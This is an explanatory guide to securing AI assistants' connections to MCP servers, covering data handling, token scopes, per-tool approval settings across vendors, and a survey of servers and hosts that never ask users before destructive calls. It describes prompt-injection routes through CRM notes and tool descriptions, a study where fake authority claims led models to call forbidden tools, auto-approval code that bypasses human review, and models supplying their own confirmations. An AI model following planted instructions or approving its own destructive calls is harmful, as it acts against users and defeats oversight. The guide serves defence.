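Even an official server can have flaws. Asana ran its own server, and the bug appears to have been there from launch. A company might therefore wait before connecting sensitive projects to a new server, and ask the operator how it keeps each customer's data separate.

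Slack has built an operator check into the way its assistant, Slackbot, connects to remote MCP servers. Slack describes three steps:

1. A developer registers the server's address in the settings of a Slack app.
2. An administrator sees which domains the app wants to reach, and approves or refuses it.
3. Each user connects, normally by signing in to the outside service.

No server is available until an administrator enables it. If the app later adds a server on a different domain, the administrator has to approve it again. That would catch an app that starts sending data to a new operator, but the domain check alone would not detect tools that an existing server adds at the same address.

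With OpenAI's Responses API, by contrast, the developer names the server in the code of each request. A company that builds on it needs to check that code or route the traffic through a gateway that allows only approved servers. OpenAI has also deprecated its built-in connectors, which spared developers from choosing a server, for models released after 1 September 2026. It directs developers to remote servers instead, which it has not verified. Anyone moving an old connector to a newer model should therefore check the server's operator again.

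### Find out where the data stays

An AI vendor's promises about data don't cover remote MCP servers. With OpenAI's Data Residency, for example, a company can choose to have its content processed and stored in Europe, but once a tool call sends data to a remote server, the server operator's rules on location and storage apply. The same is true of Zero Data Retention, OpenAI's option for customers who don't want it to keep their data. OpenAI makes the company responsible for checking that the server meets the same requirements.

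Slack applies its customers' retention policies to content from MCP activity, but the MCP servers run on infrastructure outside Slack, so those policies can't delete a copy held by a server's operator.

Copies of company data also build up with the AI vendor. When an employee searches the CRM directly, the results normally stay within systems the company controls, but when a model runs the search, they may also remain in the chat history and logs for as long as the vendor's settings allow. The Mondaq commentary calls these copies a "shadow" repository because they fall outside the original system's retention schedule and access controls. If the model has memory across sessions, the data can turn up in later chats.

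Suppose Dana Ruiz asks the company to erase everything it holds about her. The company can easily delete her CRM record, but her details may also be in the chat histories of several support employees and in the logs of the firm that runs the CRM server. Unless the company recorded where each connection sends data, it can't honestly tell her that it has erased everything.

A company's existing contracts may already rule out a connection. A company often holds data from partners and customers under terms that forbid passing it to third parties, limit which subcontractors may process it, or ban AI processing altogether. Mondaq recommends checking those terms in advance and writing down who can approve an integration and what they need to know first. For most companies, that would include at least the types of data involved, how long each party keeps the data, who has access and what gets logged.

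### Choose narrow scopes

The company should then ask for the smallest scopes that let the tools work, limiting both the data a token can reach and what its holder can do with that data. In the Drift theft, the queries that Larsen and colleagues published only read data, so a read-only token would still have allowed them. A token without access to support cases would have kept those cases out of the export.

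Scope names are a first hint of what an integration can do. Among OpenAI's older connectors, the Outlook mail connector needs only Mail.Read, while the Gmail connector uses gmail.modify, so a company that can choose its mail system would do better with Outlook. The SharePoint connector uses Sites.Read.All and Files.Read.All, which limit it to reading but, as their names suggest, cover a very large number of documents.

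Some services have no scope that is narrow enough. The example CRM, for instance, uses a single permission for both editing and deleting contacts. In such cases, the company can look for another server, set up an account with fewer rights, or accept the broad scope and rely on other controls.

Companies can manage integrations centrally instead of leaving this choice to each employee. Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization* explains how an administrator sets up a connector through the company's identity provider. The administrator chooses which roles receive it and which permissions Claude may request, and can narrow those permissions for a particular role. According to Anthropic, companies can also shorten the life of access tokens, because checking with the identity provider requires nothing from the employee. A thief would then have less time to use a stolen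 token.

### Use each person's own permissions

A server can connect to the CRM with a token tied to the account of the employee who made the request, or with a service account, a single login that everyone shares. Service accounts are easier to set up. But suppose the service account can open every customer record, while a support employee may only see customers in one region. If the assistant uses the service account, that employee can look up any customer. The CRM's logs will also show the same account for every request, whoever made it.

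An account with too many permissions also contributed to the problem in the Supabase demonstration. Snowflake recommends giving an agent only the permissions of the person it represents, not those of a shared account or of whoever set up the integration.

Products don't always make clear whether a connector identifies the individual user. Slack offers per-user tokens as its main method of authenticating to outside servers. It also supports fixed tokens shared by a whole workspace, which carry no individual identity, and advises against them for production systems with sensitive data. Yet on the same documentation page, Slack claims that every call runs as the authenticated Slack user, whichever method is used. It is hard to see how the outside service could apply a user's permissions without knowing who the user is, so a buyer should ask which method each connector uses.

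Individual permissions only help if they are sensible. Many employees can technically open databases that they never use because they would have to write queries or learn an awkward interface. Lawyers on Mondaq point out that an assistant removes that obstacle, so an employee might ask for a colleague's pay or performance reviews in plain English. Companies should fix excessive permissions before connecting a model.

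Per-user tokens don't make theft harmless either. The Vercel attack started from one employee's account, and that was enough.

### Limit connections to the groups that need them

Most employees don't need most integrations. The finance team, for example, probably doesn't need the CRM that the support team relies on. In Claude's centrally managed setup, administrators can try a connector with one team and add other teams later.

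At launch this was in beta and worked only with the identity provider Okta. It supported connectors for Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase, with Slack to follow. None of these is a dedicated CRM, so the company in the example would have to wait for its CRM vendor to add support or use ordinary sign-in. Slack lets administrators control access to each app, but it described the ability to limit an MCP server to particular users, groups or roles as "coming soon".

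Central management also has gaps. If an administrator leaves ordinary browser sign-in switched on, Claude falls back to it whenever the central route fails. This keeps people working during an outage, but it lets them connect outside the identity provider. Administrators can prevent this by requiring a connector to use only the identity provider, but Anthropic notes that employees can still add personal connectors.

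### Keep work accounts out of personal AI products

An employee might connect their work Gmail to a personal Claude account, giving an account the company doesn't control access to company mail. Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your Enterprise* describes a setting that blocks this. Once the company has proved that it owns its email domain, only Claude accounts within its organisation can connect supported services using an address on that domain.

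The setting covers 21 connectors, including Gmail, Slack, Microsoft 365 and the CRM HubSpot, but not Salesforce. If a service doesn't identify whose account is being connected, Claude allows the connection. Administrators aren't notified of blocked attempts, so they won't learn which staff tried to connect or why. Anthropic describes the setting as protection against accidents, not against someone deliberately moving data out.

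It also applies only to Claude and would not have affected Context.ai. To stop that kind of grant, a company has to control which outside applications can get tokens for its work accounts, regardless of the AI product involved. That control belongs in the work accounts' admin settings. Context.ai's *Security Update* suggests that Vercel's settings allowed the "Allow All" grant, so stricter settings might well have blocked it.

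Blocking integrations works better if employees have approved alternatives. Snowflake proposes a searchable catalogue of approved servers, with a way to request new ones. The catalogue will be more effective if new servers are added quickly, because an employee who can get a working mail connector in a day has little reason to sign up for an unknown one.

### The support assistant's connections

A review of the support assistant might end with these decisions:

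| Connection | Who runs the server | Account it uses | Permissions | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRM | The company, in place of the outside firm | Each employee's own | Read, edit and delete contacts | Support staff |
| Orders database | The company | One shared account | Read order status and dates only | Support staff |
| Mail | The mail provider | The company's support address | Send only | Trained support staff |

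The result falls short of the ideal in several places. The orders database has no separate accounts for support staff, so the company has limited the shared account to a few columns. The mail connection also uses a shared address, because customers expect replies from it.

The company also has to assess the three connections together, because combined they still meet Willison's three conditions for a leak. OpenAI suggests splitting such work into separate requests. For example, a developer who wants to compare a company's public announcement with private CRM records can collect the public facts in one request that has only web search, then pass them to a second request that has only the CRM search tool. The support assistant could likewise summarise new enquiries in a session without send_email.

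The review can't remove every dangerous call. Each employee's token will still work for delete_contact, so the company has to leave that tool out or require approval before the model calls it.

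## Setting approval for each tool

Once a company decides which servers to connect, it has to choose a setting for each of their tools. It can withhold the tool from the model, require approval for each call, or let calls run without approval. Developers using OpenAI's Responses API make this choice with two parameters, require_approval and allowed_tools. Most other products offer similar choices under other names.

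### How one approval works in OpenAI's API

When a developer lists an MCP server in an API request, they can set its require_approval parameter. Setting it to "always" requires approval for every call to that server, and "never" requires it for none. The developer can also supply an object that names the tools allowed to skip approval, and calls to the server's other tools will still require it. If the developer leaves the parameter out, every call requires approval.

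OpenAI sets the parameter to "never" in the first example of its guide because the example's server only searches public documentation. A developer who copies the example and substitutes the address of a CRM server also turns off approval for that server, perhaps without noticing.

The parameter works the same way for OpenAI's deprecated connectors, which developers select with connector_id instead of a server's address.

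With the gate on, a change to Dana Ruiz's phone number goes like this:

1. The employee types the request, and the company's application sends it to the API together with the server's details.
2. The model writes a call to update_contact. The API holds the call and returns an mcp_approval_request to the application.
3. The application decides whether to allow the call, for example by showing it to the employee.
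4. The application sends the API a new request that contains an mcp_approval_response.
5. If the answer is yes, the API calls the CRM server and gives the result to the model. It also returns an mcp_call item with the arguments and the result.

If the model then writes another call that needs approval, the process returns to step 2. The approval request looks roughly like this:

```json
{
  "type": "mcp_approval_request",
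  "id": "mcpr_81",
  "server_label": "crm",
  "name": "update_contact",
  "arguments": "{\"contact_id\": \"C-2093\", \"phone\": \"555-0142\"}"
}
```

The arguments arrive as a single string, as the Java reference page *Class ResponseInputItem.McpApprovalRequest* confirms, so the application should unpack them before showing them to anyone. The answer is shorter:

```json
{
  "type": "mcp_approval_response",
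  "approval_request_id": "mcpr_81",
  "approve": true
}
```

The identifier links the answer to one request, and each approval allows only one call. A second update needs its own approval, even if it is to the same contact. According to the companion page *Class ResponseInputItem.McpApprovalResponse*, the answer can also include a reason, so the application can record why an employee refused.

The application has to send the server's address and access token again with the approval, and the approval settings go in the same block of the request. Every part of the application that calls the API therefore needs the same settings. Otherwise, one forgotten code path could send "never" while the rest send "always".

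Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service, which companies use to build agents, has the same parameters and messages. The sample code in Microsoft's *Connect agents to Model Context Protocol servers* shows how easily a developer can mishandle repeated approvals. The Python sample checks for approval requests once, sends the answers and prints the final text, so it can't answer if the model then writes a second call that needs approval. The C# sample keeps checking until no requests remain, but it starts a new reply for each request it finds. If one response contained two requests, it would send only the last answer.

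Neither mistake lets an unreviewed call through. Employees would see the assistant stop halfway through a job. But a developer under pressure to fix it might set require_approval to "never" instead of repairing the loop.

### The API cannot tell who approved

The approval request goes to the developer's application, and the API accepts any answer that has the right form. This code approves every call without involving a person:

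```python
for item in response.output:
    if item.type == "mcp_approval_request":
        answers.append({
            "type": "mcp_approval_response",
            "approval_request_id": item.id,
            "approve": True,
        })
```

A developer might write this to get automated tests running and then forget to remove it. The company could truthfully say that its assistant has require_approval set to "always", and its logs would contain an approval for every call.

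Microsoft's Python sample asks the user for approval at the same point. It prints the server, the tool and the arguments, asks for a "y", and treats anything else as a refusal. A comment in the code tells developers to implement their own approval interface and policy before using it in production. The C# sample also asks, but first it automatically refuses calls from any server whose label it doesn't expect. A company that wants to know whether people review its assistant's calls has to check this part of the code, because the API setting alone doesn't show it.

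### Withholding a tool is stronger than forbidding it

When a developer lists the permitted tools in `allowed_tools`, the model receives only those tools' definitions. OpenAI's *Guide to Using the Responses API's MCP Tool* gives saving time and money as the main reason to use the parameter, because each definition can add hundreds of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to the context. It also suggests leaving out tools that can write data or that have financial or security implications.

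A developer could instead give the model every tool and list in the prompt the ones it may use. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested how well models obey such a list, using 507 tool definitions from services such as Stripe, Slack and HubSpot, and 200 tasks written to tempt a model into using a forbidden tool. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an agent allowed to use only analytics tools to override the access controls and refund $5,000. Other tasks named the forbidden operation directly, hinted at it, or led up to it with a harmless first request.

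Uppala gave the model between 71 and 182 tools at once, some permitted and some not. Each task ran with no guidance, then with a prompt that listed the permitted tools by name and prohibited all others, and finally with the prohibited tools removed.

| Model | Forbidden tool chosen, no guidance | Forbidden tool chosen, permitted tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tool chosen, forbidden tools removed |
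|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column follow from the design, since a model can't pick a tool that isn't on its list. The variation in the middle column is more useful. A developer who tested the prompt only on Llama might have thought it nearly good enough, then switched to Qwen and had it fail in more than a third of the tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, claims of authority like the chief financial officer's worked best, succeeding in 96% of cases with no guidance and still in 22% with the list in the prompt.

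These percentages probably overstate the problem for an ordinary assistant. All three models were small, the tasks were adversarial, and the test forced the model to call a tool each time, so it could not refuse. Uppala tried only one wording of the prompt and acknowledges that a more elaborate prompt might have done better.

A second test let the models answer without calling a tool and included 100 requests that the agent could not fulfil with its permitted tools. With the list in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call for 99% of these requests, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Haiku's result may reflect a general tendency not to call tools, since it completed fewer than 20% of the ordinary, permitted requests in the same test.

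With the forbidden tools removed, both models more often made no call when a request was impossible, but Qwen did so for 86% of these requests and Llama for only 29%. For the other 71%, Llama called a permitted tool that couldn't do the job. Similarly, if an employee asks the support assistant to remove a duplicate contact and delete_contact is missing, the model might use update_contact to blank out the record instead. Whoever withholds a tool therefore still has to decide how to handle the others.

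Even so, the case for withholding a tool doesn't depend on the exact failure rates. A written prohibition is in the model's context with any text an attacker has planted, and the model has to weigh the two. The software applies allowed_tools before the model sees anything, so no wording in an email or a CRM note can change the list. Uppala's proposed proxy, a form of gateway, also checks each call when it arrives, in case a model names a tool that isn't on its list. A company that runs its own CRM server can add the same check.

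Another OpenAI setting, defer_loading, delays loading a server's tool definitions until the model looks for them. This saves tokens, but the model can still find and call every tool, so the setting is not a safeguard, though developers could mistake it for one.

### Settings for the support assistant

The company can choose the approval setting for most of the six tools by asking how hard a call would be to undo and whether an employee could judge the call from its arguments.

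| Tool | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| search_contacts | Run | It only reads, and the employee's own CRM permissions limit the results |
| get_contact | Run | It only reads, and any email that includes the record still needs approval |
| update_contact | Ask | It overwrites data, and the employee can compare the new value with the request |
| delete_contact | Withheld | Deletion is rare and hard to undo, and staff can still do it in the CRM |
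| run_query | Run, as long as its database account can only read order status and dates | Staff need these lookups constantly, and the account can't change orders |
| send_email | Ask | Nobody can recall a sent message, and the employee can check the address and text |

Letting get_contact run without approval is the most debatable choice. OpenAI advises using approvals when sharing sensitive data, and a customer's record is sensitive. The company accepts the risk because it runs the CRM server itself, so the lookup sends nothing to an outside firm, and because send_email can't pass the record on without approval. The choice also assumes that the application blocks untrusted images and links in the model's answers. "Ask" would be safer if the outside firm still ran the server or if the application couldn't block those images.

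In the Responses API, the settings look like this. The capitalised values are placeholders.

```json
"tools": [
  {
    "type": "mcp",
    "server_label": "crm",
    "server_url": "CRM_SERVER_ADDRESS",
    "authorization": "EMPLOYEE_TOKEN",
    "allowed_tools": ["search_contacts", "get_contact", "update_contact"],
    "require_approval": {
      "never": { "tool_names": ["search_contacts", "get_contact"] }
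    }
  },
  {
    "type": "mcp",
    "server_label": "orders",
    "server_url": "ORDERS_SERVER_ADDRESS",
    "authorization": "READ_ONLY_ACCOUNT_TOKEN",
    "allowed_tools": ["run_query"],
    "require_approval": "never"
  },
  {
    "type": "mcp",
    "server_label": "mail",
    "server_url": "MAIL_SERVER_ADDRESS",
    "authorization": "SUPPORT_MAILBOX_TOKEN",
    "allowed_tools": ["send_email"],
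    "require_approval": "always"
  }
]
```

The name delete_contact isn't listed anywhere, so the model isn't given that tool. The update_contact tool is in the first list but not the second, so the model can call it, but the API requests approval each time. The application leaves out the third block for staff who haven't been trained to send mail through the assistant.

Listing the permitted tools in allowed_tools also protects the company when a server changes. If the CRM server gains a merge_contacts tool, it won't be available to the model until a developer adds its name to the list. Without allowed_tools, the model could call the new tool, though the API would still require approval because the tool isn't among those that skip it. If the developer had also set require_approval to "never" for the whole server, calls to the new tool would run without review. Neither allowed_tools nor the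 list of tools that skip approval helps if the server changes what get_contact does but keeps its name.

According to OpenAI's *Module* page for its Ruby library, the object that exempts tools from approval has a read_only field as well as tool_names. If read_only relies on the server's own annotations, a destructive tool wrongly labeled as read-only could run without approval. Naming each tool takes a minute longer than exempting every read-only one, but it avoids that risk.

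### Why run_query doesn't fit a single setting

The setting for run_query works only because of the limits on its database account. The tool takes one argument, a piece of database code, and these two calls look the same to any rule based on the tool's name:

```sql
SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = 5512;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 5512;
```

The first looks up an order and the second deletes it. OpenAI's filter has no field for arguments, so require_approval treats them alike.

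If the account could change orders, all three settings would have serious drawbacks. With "run", the deletion would happen without anyone approving it. With "ask", staff would have to approve database code every time a customer wanted to know whether a parcel had shipped, and most of them couldn't tell a safe query from a dangerous one. Withholding the tool would leave the assistant unable to answer one of the most common questions it gets. Marking the tool as read-only wouldn't help, because the tool can also change orders.

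The company runs this server, so it can split the tool in two. A get_order_status tool that takes only an order number could run without approval, and a separate cancel_order tool could require approval and take an argument that support staff understand. When a company doesn't control the server, it can restrict the account, as in the example, or add its own rule that checks the arguments.

### The same choices in Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's products

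The settings below are as the vendors documented them in December 2026, except Foundry's, which come from Microsoft documentation dated April. In ChatGPT, connectors are called "apps" and their tools are called "actions".

| Product | Withhold | Ask | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Responses API | Leave the tool out of allowed_tools | require_approval: "always" | require_approval: "never", for a whole server or for named tools |
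| Claude connectors | Blocked | Needs approval | Always allow, if the employee also chooses it |
| ChatGPT workspaces | Switch off the action, where the app permits this | Always ask | Allow read actions, Allow low-risk actions or Allow all actions |
| Microsoft Foundry | Leave the tool out of allowed_tools | Require approval | Don't require approval |

Claude's settings most closely match the three in the example. An administrator can block delete_contact, set update_contact to "Needs approval", and set the two lookup tools to "Always allow". Anthropic enforces these settings on its own servers, so they apply in its web, desktop and mobile apps. They don't cover connectors that an employee runs on their own computer.

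"Always allow" lets each employee turn off the prompts for that tool. The prompts stay on until the employee does so. With "Needs approval", employees can't turn them off.

On Enterprise plans, administrators can set a policy for the whole organisation and separate limits for each role. Suppose an employee is on both the support team, whose role requires approval for update_contact, and the sales team, whose role always allows it. Claude takes the more permissive role setting, "Always allow", then compares it with the organisation's policy and applies the stricter of the two. If the organisation's policy is also "Always allow", the support team's restriction has no effect on this employee. Limits that must apply to everyone therefore belong in the organisation's policy.

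Role limits apply only to people whose account type is "Custom", so an administrator who tests them from an ordinary owner account may not see what employees see. Anthropic suggests that most organisations start with read-only connectors and add write access once a team has shown that it needs it, with approval from the person responsible for data risk.

ChatGPT instead has separate controls for who can use an app, which actions the app offers, and when ChatGPT asks before using it, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. For the example CRM, an administrator could switch off deletion and choose "Allow read actions", which lets lookups run and makes ChatGPT ask before changes. That matches the table of settings above, but some apps don't let administrators switch individual actions on or off, so the company must either accept all the actions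 or refuse the app.

Administrators can also decide what happens when an app gains new actions. They can enable all of them, enable only the read-only ones, or disable them all. Disabling new actions doesn't affect any that are already on, so someone still has to review those.

"Allow low-risk actions" leaves more of the judgement to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* gives examples of actions that may need extra review: sending messages, creating or editing records, changing access settings, making purchases and sharing sensitive personal information. ChatGPT may either ask about a higher-risk action or refuse it. A company that needs a prompt before every CRM update should choose "Allow read actions" or "Always ask" instead.

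These settings cover ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Workspace agents, which staff build for particular jobs, have separate controls that the builder sets, so an administrator who has chosen "Always ask" for conversations still has to check how each agent handles the same app. The labels also change. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page listed "Any changes", "Important actions" and "Never ask". A security policy will therefore last longer if it describes the behaviour the company wants instead of quoting menu labels.

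Microsoft splits the choice across several products. Microsoft 365 administrators use a Tools page to control which MCP servers agents can use. Foundry leaves approval to the developer's code. Microsoft's .NET source file *HostedMcpServerToolApprovalMode.cs* has a similar set of choices, named never, always and requireSpecific.

Microsoft (2026) announced a switch for Copilot Studio, where staff can build agents. The switch requires approval for a particular tool in a particular agent, and the approval prompt appears wherever people use the agent, such as in Teams. On 1 September, Microsoft listed the feature as in development and planned a general release that month, so a company should confirm that it has the switch before relying on it.

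### How long an approval lasts

An employee may approve more than one call with a single click. In the Responses API and Foundry, an approval always covers one call. ChatGPT's approval card has an "Allow once" button that does the same. It can also offer "Allow low-risk actions", which approves the current action and later low-risk actions on the same connected account. Microsoft's planned prompt for Copilot Studio includes an option to approve a tool for the rest of the session.

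Approval works differently across Claude's products. In ordinary chat, Claude asks before each call to a tool set to "Needs approval". In Claude Cowork, which carries out longer tasks, employees by default give approval once per task for tools that can write data, even if every other setting is "Always allow". In shared channels, Anthropic gives employees an "Allow" button that starts a whole piece of work in auto mode. Claude then uses the employee's connectors as needed and checks again before posting anything that seems sensitive.

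The developer Hartherz warns in *Claude*, a short guide to read-only connectors, that tools set to "Needs approval" count as allowed when auto mode is on. Anthropic's documentation on roles doesn't mention such an exception, so the setting is worth checking in a test account before staff get access.

How long an approval lasts matters most for tools like send_email. An employee who approves one message to Dana Ruiz has read the address and the text. If that click also approves the rest of the session, text planted in the next customer's record could lead to a second message that nobody reads before it goes out. For update_contact and send_email, the company should choose single-call approval wherever the product offers it, and should assume that a product with only task-wide approval will run most of those calls unreviewed.

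### What a single approval does not cover

Even an approval limited to one call covers only the arguments of that call. The server receives some information before anyone approves anything, because OpenAI's API contacts it to fetch the list of tools and passes along any access token the developer supplied. The API then puts the server's tool descriptions into the model's context. A dishonest operator could therefore obtain a working token and plant instructions in a description before the application receives its first approval request.

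An approval also doesn't control what the server's operator does with the data afterwards. OpenAI suggests that developers skip approvals once they feel comfortable trusting a server, because the prompts slow things down. A month of approvals can show that the model sends sensible arguments, but not how many copies of the data the operator has kept, so developers also have to check the operator itself.

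Approval also doesn't cover the tool's reply. With the Responses API, OpenAI makes the call and passes the result directly to the model, so the company's application can't inspect it first. By the time the application can read the result, the model may have written its next call. If that call is to a tool that doesn't require approval, the API forwards it immediately. OpenAI has built-in safeguards against hidden instructions but still tells developers to review what goes in and out.

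The most practical remedy is to make the server return less data. OpenAI notes that many servers return entire records, such as a full Stripe invoice, when the model needs only a few fields. The company's CRM server could return the name, phone number and email address by default and leave out the notes field, which contains text from strangers. A separate tool could return the notes when an employee asks for a summary of new enquiries.

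Finally, a record can change after the model reads it and before the employee approves the update. Suppose the employee leaves the prompt open over lunch, and meanwhile Dana Ruiz gives a colleague a newer number, which the colleague saves. When the employee clicks "Allow", the older number replaces the newer one, even though the arguments match those in the prompt. The CRM server can prevent this by rejecting an update if the record has changed since the assistant last read it.

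## Checking that a person is actually asked

Setting a tool to "ask" doesn't guarantee that anyone sees a question. With MCP, the host can prompt the user before forwarding a call, or the server can send a question through elicitation after receiving the call, which the host then relays to the user. If the developers on each side assume that the other side handles this, the user gets no prompt.

### How each side leaves the question to the other

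Some developers have written this assumption down. Yao and colleagues found a server for the mapping software QGIS that skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". A server for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, by default lets a call proceed without confirmation if the host can't relay the question. The makers of agent toolkits deliberately leave approval to the developers who build applications with them.

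A server can check whether the host is able to relay a question to the user, but not whether the host has already prompted them. Under the protocol's July 2026 revision, a host that supports elicitation must declare this in every request (Model Context Protocol, *Elicitation*, 2026). The host can support forms that it displays itself, links to a web page, or both. A server must not send a type of question that the host hasn't declared.

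The specification also requires servers to handle cases where the user declines, closes the question without answering, or never sees it because the host fails to process it. It doesn't state whether a server should go ahead with a deletion (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed) when the host can't ask the user.

### What happens when a server fails open

Yao and colleagues describe a database server from the official MCP registry, the project's public list of servers. Its tool for deleting a database asks the user to confirm through elicitation, but proceeds without asking if the host doesn't support it. Suppose a developer connects this server to the coding assistant Cline and asks it to remove an old test database called orders_test:

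1. The model gets the name wrong and writes a call to delete the live database, orders.
2. Cline, which by default has no approval step for MCP calls, forwards the call immediately.
3. The server checks whether the host can relay a question. By default, Cline can't.
4. The server deletes the live database and reports success.

The server's author did write a confirmation step, but it never ran. The same thing would happen with the default settings of LibreChat, a chat application, and of two toolkits, Semantic Kernel and the OpenAI Agents SDK. A small change to the server would have saved the database:

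```python
# Fails open
if not host_can_ask:
    delete_database(name)

# Fails closed
if not host_can_ask:
    return "Refused: this host cannot ask the user."
```

Who asks the person for approval therefore depends on both the host and the tool. The table lists example hosts from the same study, with their default settings.

| Host | Tool that never asks | Tool that asks but fails open | Tool that asks and fails closed |
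|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and relays questions (VS Code) | Host asks | Both ask | Both ask |
| Only prompts (Gemini CLI, Zed) | Host asks | Host asks | Host asks, then the server refuses |
| Only relays questions (Goose, Open WebUI) | Nobody asks | Server asks | Server asks |
| Does neither (Cline, LibreChat) | Nobody asks | Nobody asks | Server refuses |

A server that does ask also has to interpret the answer correctly. Model Context Protocol defines three responses: accept, decline and cancel. With a form, "accept" means the user submitted it. If the form has a checkbox for confirming the deletion, a user could leave it empty and click "Submit", so the server has to read the checkbox's value as well as the response. The server can also set a default value, which hosts should fill in for the user, so a careless server author could present a box that is already ticked. With a link, "accept"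 means only that the user agreed to open the page, and the server still has to find out what they did there.

The answer also reaches the server through the host, so the server has to trust that a person gave it. Several toolkits let application developers write their own code to handle questions. As with OpenAI's approval requests, that code could accept every question.

### Five levels of server confirmation

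Yao and colleagues surveyed how servers in the registry handle destructive tools, which they sorted into five tiers by default behaviour.

| Tier | What the server does | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Neither asks nor labels the tool destructive | 70% |
| T1 | Labels the tool destructive but doesn't ask | 20% |
| T2 | Requires a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
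| T3 | Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise runs the call | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%) fall into the first two tiers, which have no confirmation on the server.

T2 can look safer than it is. The simplest check is the `confirm=true` argument from the injection runs, which models often supplied without asking anyone. Some servers instead return a preview of the deletion and a one-time code, but the code also goes to the model, which can send it straight back. Others start with a trial run that the model can turn off. None of these is an approval gate, because the model still decides whether the call goes ahead.

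A preview can still help a model detect its own mistake. It can also give the user useful information, but only if the host prompts the user for approval before the second call.

Some T4 tools don't need elicitation because they send the user to a separate approval page outside MCP, which works with any host. The estimates for T3 and T4 rest on very few servers, so the researchers gave no confidence intervals for them.

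### How the researchers counted

The registry listed 29,242 GitHub repositories. Yao and colleagues narrowed these to 17,554 public repositories written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript, leaving out archived projects and copies of other repositories. They picked the 200 with the most stars and 800 at random from the rest, then read the code without running it.

A program found 16,711 tools in the 1,000 repositories and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, using clues such as "delete" or "send" in the name. The researchers then sampled 366 of the flagged tools. Two language models from different companies labelled each tool separately, and a third settled their disagreements. The models classed 269 of the 366 tools as destructive.

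When the researchers listed every tool in 40 of the repositories, they found that the program had failed to flag 83% of the destructive ones. All the missed tools belonged to the three lowest tiers. The estimates above include them, which makes the 90% figure more believable than one based only on flagged tools. That figure stayed between 87% and 91% when the researchers left out any one of the repositories with missed tools. The division between T0 and T1 is much less certain, with an interval of 43% to 88% for T0 and 6.1% to 44% for T1.

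Because models assigned the labels, two people checked a sample of 60 tools. They agreed with the models' tier for 58 of them. They also agreed with the models on whether a tool was destructive in 51 of the 56 cases where they felt sure. In the other five, the models had labelled as destructive an action that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. The survey therefore probably counts somewhat too many tools as destructive, but its tiers look reliable.

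Even servers that use elicitation often fail to protect the user. Of the 1,000 repositories, 36 mentioned elicitation, and 19 had tools that by default ask before doing something destructive, 168 tools in all. When the host can't relay the question to the user, 38 of these tools refuse to run, 30 run anyway, and 100 fall back on a confirmation that the model can supply. A company that chooses a server because its documentation describes a confirmation step should find out what the server does when it can't ask the user.

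### What hosts do by default

Yao and colleagues also examined 41 popular open-source hosts (25 applications and 16 toolkits). They traced what happens to an ordinary MCP tool call in a fresh installation of each application and in the simplest documented use of each toolkit.

| Default behaviour | Applications | Toolkits |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts before ordinary calls | 7 | 0 |
| Uses tool annotations to decide whether to prompt | 1 | 0 |
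| Uses a model to decide | 1 | 0 |
| Has no approval step | 16 | 16 |

The seven hosts that prompt for approval include VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed. Only Codex CLI uses annotations. Qwen Code began as a copy of Gemini CLI, but its developers replaced the approval prompt with a model that judges each call. The 32 hosts with no approval step include n8n and Dify, which companies can use to build automated workflows.

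A "destructive" annotation did not change whether 39 of the 41 hosts prompted for approval. Some of them prompted with or without the label, and the others didn't prompt even when it was present. Tool authors therefore can't rely on a correct label to make most hosts prompt.

Some hosts prompt only for certain actions, which could mislead a buyer. LobeHub, for example, prompts before running certain shell commands or accessing files that hold credentials. A demonstration with a dangerous shell command would show a prompt, but a delete_contact call to a user-added server would run without one.

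Seven of the toolkits offer an approval option that developers can switch on. Five others let developers insert their own code before each call, and that code could ask the user. The remaining four have neither, so developers would have to build an approval gate themselves.

AI coding agents did the tracing. A second agent from a different vendor independently traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same conclusion on all of them. The researchers also ran seven hosts against a test server, and the decisions to prompt, block or delete matched the code.

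### How often nobody asks

Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 41 hosts and worked out whether the call would run without an approval step under default settings. It would in 74.9% of all pairs, and in 60.7% of pairs with the 25 hosts that are applications.

Whether a person is asked depends mostly on the host application's default. Sixteen of the 25 applications (64%) have no approval step, so 64% of application-server pairs would run tool calls unapproved if servers did nothing. Servers that ask for approval or refuse the call reduce that share by only 3.3 percentage points, to 60.7%.

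The result therefore depends heavily on which hosts the researchers included. They also classified seven closed-source applications from their documentation, among them Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor. Adding these lowered the share for applications from 60.7% to 47.5%, about the drop expected if all seven ask for approval by default. A company that uses one of those products may be in a much better position than the headline figure suggests.

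These figures describe software with its default settings. They count a rarely used tool in an obscure application as much as a common tool in a popular one, apart from adjustments for sampling. The share of destructive calls that run without approval in companies may differ from 60.7%, because an administrator may have switched a gate on, or an employee may have effectively switched one off by clicking "always allow".

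### Which changes would help most

The researchers then recalculated the results for the 25 applications under three possible changes. The last column covers tools that the program flagged but the models judged not to be destructive.

| Change | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs the server refuses | Harmless flagged pairs where the user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
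| Every host relays elicitation questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool's label says it is safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person confirms | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Most destructive tools never send the user a question, so making every host relay questions would help little. A company shouldn't treat "supports elicitation" on a feature list as evidence that its staff will see a question.

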